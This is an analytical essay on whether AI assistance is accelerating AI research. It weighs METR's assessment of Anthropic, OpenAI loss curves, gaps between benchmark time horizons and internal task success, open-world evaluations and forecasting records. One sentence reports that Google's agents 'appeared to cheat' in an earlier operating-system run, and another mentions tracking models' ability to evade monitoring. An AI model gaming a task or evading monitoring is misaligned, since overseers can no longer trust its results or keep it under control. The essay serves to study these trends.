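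| One-off recovery | Returns to a slower pace, perhaps 0.044 a year | No change at companies that never stalled | Drops once, then falls slowly |

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a first test of the predictions about other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI test on different text, so only the slopes are comparable. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

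That result supports gw on one point, since a stall peculiar to OpenAI would exaggerate its later acceleration. But a recovery at OpenAI can't explain an acceleration at Anthropic, which had not stalled. If Anthropic's acceleration is real, it has another cause, which may also explain some of OpenAI's.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already looked for such a cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

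METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

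Adding other developers' models to the calculation lowered the figure to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is much less certain about the cause. It guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not responsible. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

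The guess of 80% leaves out part of the picture, in the view of Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training finished models, and a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

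where labour includes work done by AI. To double progress with labour alone, a company would need 3.5 times as much of it. If computing power grows in proportion, doubling both is enough, and labour then accounts for 55% of the doubling. Part of that labour comes from newly hired people. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from computing power. The distinction matters for forecasts because, under Tadepalli's account, a shortage of chips would slow the acceleration even if the AI kept getting better.

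### The evidence the public cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and its reason for these redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

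Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement partly on trust. They have some reason to, since METR disclosed the redactions, listed what it could not discuss and reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also reported that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how the company divided computing power between safety and capabilities. But the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

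The redactions may also hide some explanations more than others. A company that wants to protect trade secrets will remove details of its best new methods, including those its staff found without AI. One Anthropic researcher's published answer reads, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can tell that the researcher favors an explanation other than AI, but not which one.

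An earlier report from Anthropic shows that a public estimate can leave out much of the uncertainty in the private one. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was compatible with the private estimate but sounded far more definite.

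The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for acceleration of this kind. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

### One speed-up at each company

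The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that the Anthropic result shows anything new. The best ECI score among all companies began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that this acceleration happened at OpenAI, which then held the lead for a while. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

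Each company has doubled its pace only once. If reasoning had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the leading scores would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's change should not be the same one OpenAI went through a year earlier, when it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Combined figures can mislead because total growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth accelerated because Anthropic made up a growing share of the revenue.

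METR's findings partly agree with nostalgebraist's account, since METR thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But its estimate that AI accounts for most of the *current* acceleration relies on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. A delayed switch to reasoning would change the slope of Anthropic's trend once and then leave it straight, whereas growing help from AI should keep steepening it.

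The dates of trend breaks are too uncertain to match a break reliably to a particular model's release. Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizon that October. Both accelerations are supposed to reflect the same shift to reasoning and reinforcement learning, but the estimated dates are six months apart, so matching a break to a release can easily be wrong by that much.

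### Several lines through the same points

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had a Claude model redraw METR's chart of AECI scores with different trend lines. The crucial model is Claude Mythos Preview, from a new and more capable family than the Opus models that had been Anthropic's best. dprkay expected it to show up as a sudden jump. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one matches the points quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow researchers time to make use of it, the ratio is 1.69.

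Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could argue for that reading. Including the newest models also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A one-time jump in progress brings all later forecast dates forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings more distant dates forward by more. The table shows how much progress each reading implies over the next two years, measured in years at Anthropic's old pace.

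| Reading | Slope compared with the old one | Progress over the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| A single step at Mythos (public models only) | 1.0 | 2.0 years |
| METR's lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 2.2 years |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 2.8 years |
| dprkay, a jump and then a steeper line | 1.63 | 3.3 years |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 3.8 years |
| METR's highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 5.8 years |

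dprkay also drew a line through the recent Opus models alone, which rises by 34.8 points a year. The line for the Mythos models rises by only 27 to 29. Since the Mythos models score higher, the two lines would soon cross, and either the weaker family would overtake the stronger one or at least one of the lines has to bend. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are partly catching up by learning from Mythos. A good fit to the past therefore does not mean that a line can continue.

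dprkay's tentative view is that Anthropic's pace has recently reached about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are large. Another possibility is that capability indices tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

### Why the measures disagree

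The ECI shows no trend break to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.3 Codex, the best model of early February 2026, at 156.2. If the slope had doubled that month from 14 points a year to 28, the best score in June would have been 165 or more. It was 162, close to what the old slope would have given.

This is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. METR measured one company's models, including unreleased ones, from October 2025. The best public ECI score comes from whichever company is ahead, so it can rise steadily while a company that had been behind speeds up.

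The conflict with the loss record is harder to resolve. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their AECI scores, and oaoage lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. The loss hardly moved from GPT-4o to o3, because much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

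Reinforcement learning explains how scores can rise while loss stays flat. The puzzle in 2026 was the reverse, with loss falling quickly but scores rising no faster than before. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, which suggests that lower loss improves scores. At that rate, the drop in loss between February and June would have added about 20 points by itself, but the best ECI score rose by only six. One pair of models is a weak basis for a conversion rate, but the gap between 20 points and six is large.

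On 5 December Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher than another with the same loss. The ECI and METR's own capability index let models write as much as they find useful, so both indices reflect this skill, which loss does not measure. Techkoll reports that METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its main research.

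This can explain 2026 only if improvements in the use of output slowed at about the time improvements in loss sped up. Otherwise the two would have added up and the indices would have steepened. The two changes may be connected, because pretraining and reinforcement learning compete for a company's computing power and staff, and OpenAI may have moved resources from one to the other.

An older result loosely fits the hypothesis. Epoch AI found no acceleration in 2024 on WeirdML, a machine learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning did not focus on such restricted conditions. If the 2024 gains came mainly from models working at greater length, they would not show up on a test that limits this. The 2026 gains should show up on WeirdML if they come from better pretraining.

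Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with basing a safety limit on it. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change the measured loss through choices about training and test format. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be the more dangerous way to make progress. The second problem is a case of Goodhart's law, and it affects forecasts too.

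### Data that would separate the explanations

METR's table of redactions shows what information outsiders lack. The most useful item on it would be estimates of algorithmic progress, which show how much less computing power a company needs to reach the same result as before. If that saving has grown faster since early 2026, better research by people or AI is responsible; otherwise, the lower losses came from larger training runs.

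Such estimates need a stated scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that had known the method for years would see most of the benefit only when it built the larger model, and it could mistake the effect of more computing power for a burst of new ideas. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to distinguish the two.

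Loss figures from more companies would test gw's explanation, which applies only to OpenAI. Mowshowitz calls on every leading developer to publish them, even if at first they can be compared only between models from the same company. Kaplan says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others, and proposes tracking general capability alongside the ability to evade monitoring and AI's effect on the speed of AI research. Running old and new models on the same benchmark with a fixed output limit would test METR's hypothesis about output.

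Some evidence does not depend on the companies. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. METR has also separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These records cover only a small part of AI research, but anyone can check them.

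OpenAI's next few models will also help show whether the acceleration is lasting or a one-off recovery, if the company keeps publishing their losses. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will fall 0.11 more in twelve months than at the rate of 0.044 a year that a one-off recovery implies. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it should be visible by the end of 2027 even with a handful of new data points.

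## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite test of success. Much ordinary work has neither. In 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails when most take less than an hour to write.

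To answer an email about a job, an AI has to know whether the person wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it has to know what people said about it last week. Giving the AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording every conversation at work would raise privacy and security problems. Epoch AI adds two reasons why AIs with one-hour horizons had automated so few one-hour tasks: horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more.

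### Horizons in other kinds of work

In a 2025 follow-up for METR, Kwa and Cheng applied the time-horizon method outside software. Summarising the results in January 2026, Kwa wrote that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. He estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

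If time horizons in both areas double every 131 days, the area where they are 40 to 100 times shorter is roughly 23 to 29 months behind. But a weak area can also catch up. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, people succeeded 73% of the time, while the best AI in spring 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Epoch AI expected AI to pass 85% by the end of that year.

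Time horizons can also be far longer in a narrow field than elsewhere. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time. Still, some researchers then regarded chess as a good guide to general intelligence, and a forecaster who agreed would have been badly wrong.

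Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that across economic tasks, the time a person needs is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed. Kwa mentions a similar result within software but does not know the reason for it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

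A horizon means little where task length barely predicts success. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours, but halving the length of a task raises its odds of success by only 22%. Its 80% horizon would then be about one minute. For such work it makes more sense to report success rates by type of task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, because models reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail others that most people find simple.

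### Why automatic grading favours AI

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can score, since human graders are slow and expensive. AI developers prefer them for the same reason, and can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning. Kwa concludes that to keep such tasks from overstating real ability, benchmark designers have to make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

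Developers find reinforcement learning much harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. They have therefore trained their models most heavily on work where success is clear and quick to confirm, which is also the kind that benchmarks measure. A high score can reflect real skill at that work and still be a poor guide to performance on other work.

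The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the pace of progress. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark designers, mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within one or two years. Such benchmarks seldom include tasks that are likely to stay out of reach for a decade. Including them would make the average score rise more slowly.

### Naam's comparison with company data

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had few figures on how often AI succeeded at the work researchers actually gave it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, provided some. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four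 to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published a second edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

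Three days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons implied by benchmarks with OpenAI's data and similar data that Google had published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. METR had not published horizons for most recent models, so Naam converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. The table shows how many times longer each benchmark horizon was than the one he estimated from the companies' own work, all at 80% success.

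| Horizon compared with internal work | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own models, converted from ECI scores | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| The best model on 1 September, converted from its ECI score (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He thinks the forecasters should now revise their forecasts, though he does not blame them, since they had no such data when they built their models.

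An 80% horizon can be estimated from success rates at two task lengths. This estimate uses 2.8 hours as the typical length in OpenAI's shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one. The October odds of success were 0.85 to 1 at the shorter length and 0.54 to 1 at the longer, so doubling the length cuts the odds by 37%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. At the same rate, raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 takes about 3.4 halvings of the shorter length, which gives 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure.

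### How large the gap is

Nobody measured the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours directly, and METR's original tasks are too short to measure such a long horizon reliably. With the slopes typical of METR's curves, it would correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly 125 to 270 hours, or three to seven working weeks.

A cruder conversion gives a much shorter horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 165 on 1 September 2026, which implies a 50% horizon of 30 hours and an 80% horizon of three to six hours. The 80% horizon is still 15 to 32 times OpenAI's internal figure, but well below 133 times.

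The larger ratios also compare the best model from any company to work that OpenAI's and Google's staff did with their own tools, so part of the ratio may reflect one company's lead over another. The matched ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem.

The internal figure is at least as uncertain. The next table starts from the 16 minutes calculated above and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Internal 80% horizon |
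|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours was 42% instead of 46% | 3 minutes |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours was 50% instead of 46% | 36 minutes |
| One task in five was impossible, and the calculation leaves such tasks out | 44 minutes |
| Newcomers would need 5 to 18 times as long as OpenAI's estimates | 1.4 to 4.9 hours |

A change of four percentage points matters so much because both success rates are below 50%, and the curve has to extend a long way to reach 80%. Reliable success rates for tasks of a few minutes would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

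The last row concerns the unit of measurement. METR times newcomers to a codebase, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same repairs. OpenAI's bands rest on estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the estimates describe a researcher who already knows OpenAI's code, 12 minutes of that person's time could equal 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. A ratio of 33 would then shrink to between about 2 and 7. This factor of 5 to 18 is much larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for errors in METR's own timings.

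The 12-minute internal horizon also falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If the same holds for OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement in ability could raise the horizon from 12 minutes to 30. A ratio of two horizons would then exaggerate the difference in ability.

Other features of the data support Naam's argument. OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and agents may well do worse on work that is hard to judge. People also tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to handle. A random sample of a researcher's work might therefore produce an even shorter horizon.

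Naam addresses three objections at the end of his essay: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks were impossible. His matched ratios largely answer the objection about Anthropic, because they compare OpenAI and Google with their own models. He has little data on Anthropic itself, and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI. As for the ECI, his comparison with *AI 2027* does not depend on converting ECI scores. But *AI 2027* is a forecast, so a mismatch with it shows that the forecast was too high, not that benchmarks overstate ability.

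Impossible tasks explain only part of the gap. If OpenAI's models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, they should succeed at over 90% of feasible tasks in both bands. The observed rates were 46% and 35%, so about half of the shorter tasks and three-fifths of the longer ones would have to be impossible. Researchers would be unlikely to keep paying for agents to attempt these tasks if so many were impossible.

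Naam is therefore right that the tests overstate what AI can do unaided in this kind of work, but a factor of 33 is a poor estimate of how much, because the difference in units alone could account for most of that factor.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap between test results and ordinary work only delays a forecast, but a growing gap would make the trend misleading. Whether the gap is growing depends on which success rate one looks at.

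| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, which agrees with Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and its figure of 131 days for models since 2023. The two horizons grew at different rates because success rose more on long tasks than it would have if the curve of success against task length had simply shifted, so the curve became flatter. The 50% horizon deserves more weight because it is much closer to the task lengths that OpenAI reported on.

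Either figure could mislead, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Suppose a band contained only these two kinds of task. If the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% even if the AI had not improved. OpenAI found that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring by August than in January. It also found that they were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates. To separate changes in the tasks from improvement in the AI, OpenAI could give an old model and a new one the same sample of requests.

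### METR's tests of judgement

On 20 November, the day before Naam's essay, METR published its own attempt to measure how well AI does less tidy work. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes the relevant abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". They included longer tasks with automatic scoring, as well as some tasks that need judgement and matter for automating AI research.

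Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must therefore be lower than actual usefulness. A count of useful designs would have shown no progress, because improvements below the threshold of usefulness don't change the count.

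Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Graders can disagree, and their standards may change as they see better work. Automatic scoring avoids both problems, but it only works when someone has defined success in advance.

OpenAI's results agree with METR's. The company reported that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Researchers disagree about what this means. If models lack judgement, more training on gradable tasks may help little. If they mainly lack information about the company and its projects, better access to records could close much of the gap without a better model.

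### From more output to better results

Even reliable measures of task success would not show how much faster the whole job gets done. Kwa notes that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many corrections will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate the time saved, he would want to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand.

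Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed AI's effect on programmers from coding to finished products. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A bottleneck elsewhere could produce this pattern. If coding takes up a share *s* of the time a release needs, and AI makes coding *k* times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole release = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

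An increase of 180% means *k* is 2.8. Releases would then speed up by 30% if coding made up 36% of the work. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, unless AI also helped with design, testing and decisions about what to build. The calculation treats activity as speed, which overstates the AI's effect if some of the extra code never gets used.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra work was not mostly faulty. But staff can also meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the share of reversed changes misses faults that nobody has found yet and changes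 that work but that no customer wants.

The two results are compatible. One concerns changes to code, an early product of a programmer's work. The other follows the work as far as releases and downloads, and the effect of AI gets smaller at these later stages.

Reports about AI research often confuse effort with output. OpenAI stated in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) reported this as "more than three days of research output". But an agent that runs for eight hours and fails has used a workday of effort without producing anything. The Rundown AI reports that the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October, and correctly warns that running time is a poor measure of quality.

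### The chain from delegation to progress

In September 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, described the steps between delegating tasks to AI and faster AI progress. Companies have published figures for several of these steps, and The Rundown AI collects many of the figures.

| Point between delegation and progress | Published figures | Main weakness |
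|---|---|---|
| Researchers delegate work | The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Spending is not success, and Claude supplied some of Anthropic's ratings |
| AI completes it | 46% of tasks of 2 to 4 hours at OpenAI, and 35% of those of 4 to 8 hours | The mix of tasks changed |
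| Researchers do more | More code, and a record number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in August | Computing power also grew |
| Models improve faster | 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | The cause is uncertain |

There is much less evidence about what connects these points. More experiments lead to better models only if researchers choose good experiments and have the computing power to run them. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

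In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, but the answer suggests that researchers think the agents do useful work.

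Checking results can also reduce the gain. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can find such an error by reading the argument, but it may take an expensive experiment to expose a mistaken idea about how to train a model.

If models improved faster and nothing else had changed, AI help would be a natural explanation, even with gaps in the evidence linking test results to that improvement. But computing power and staff also changed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the cause.

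### Open-world evaluations

Researchers can study ordinary work more directly by giving AI agents a single long, realistic task and examining in detail what the agents do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, call such studies open-world evaluations. They argue that benchmarks cannot cover such tasks, partly because each attempt costs so much.

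Their example is Google's announcement in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Further down in the announcement, Google disclosed that the prompt ran to "many thousands of lines", but not how many attempts it had taken to write. Google also said that nobody had guided or corrected the final run, but did not define what would have counted as human intervention. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, and Google's team had added safeguards and started again.

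The choice of task was another problem, because students often build small operating systems in university courses and many examples are online. Google acknowledged that the agents might have reproduced existing code but reported no check for this. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. Rabanser and colleagues still credit Google for publishing the cost, and accept that the demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

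Anyone who reports such a result should also state the number of attempts, including trial runs. If the agents had only a 10% chance of success each time, a team that tried seven times would still be more likely than not to succeed at least once. At that success rate, each working system would cost over $9,000 on average.

Better reporting would fix several of these faults. An independent evaluator could publish the instructions, list every human intervention, search the finished code for copied passages and release the logs. The logs are especially useful because readers can see from them why an agent failed, whereas its benchmark score is zero whether it misunderstood the goal or lost its internet connection.

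Open-world evaluations are less suited to measuring trends because they cover few tasks, chosen by the evaluator, and studies of different tasks are hard to compare. Repeating the same task with each new model would help, but once an evaluator has published the code and logs, later models may have trained on them. Evaluators therefore have to choose between letting others check their work and keeping the task usable as a test.

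## How forecasts have compared with what happened

Many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 can now be checked, so readers can judge forecasters by their results as well as their arguments. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that the largest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little progress. Company leaders mostly expected slightly too much.

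Some of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, a three-year series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as an effort to track numerically what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He also uses a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

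| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers | When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Experts, superforecasters and public | Chance that AI solves or greatly helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% | Happened in 2026 |
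| Most LEAP panellists | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most LEAP panellists | Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Todd | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track in October |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
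| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027* | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Company leaders | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Yes | Missed the deadline |

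The AI Digest rows are an exception to Todd's "almost everyone". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judges the median forecasts basically right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more and clearly too low only on Cybench. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. They also overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

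While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, which helped the forecasters. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents forecast much higher scores.

LEAP panellists also knew about o3, yet most of them forecast less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey had been 40% for the end of 2025. The two surveys may have counted scores differently, but a lack of information can't easily explain why the later forecasts were lower.

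### Famous mathematical problems

The largest forecasting error concerned problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a problem of this kind, but it took less than two. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November.

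The exact year of 2054 deserves little weight. In the 2023 survey from the same series, the median was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The later survey gave a later date, although AI had improved in between. Other medians moved the opposite way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

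Some of this instability comes from the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. But it seems unlikely that any reasonable choice could move a forecast from 2054 to 2026.

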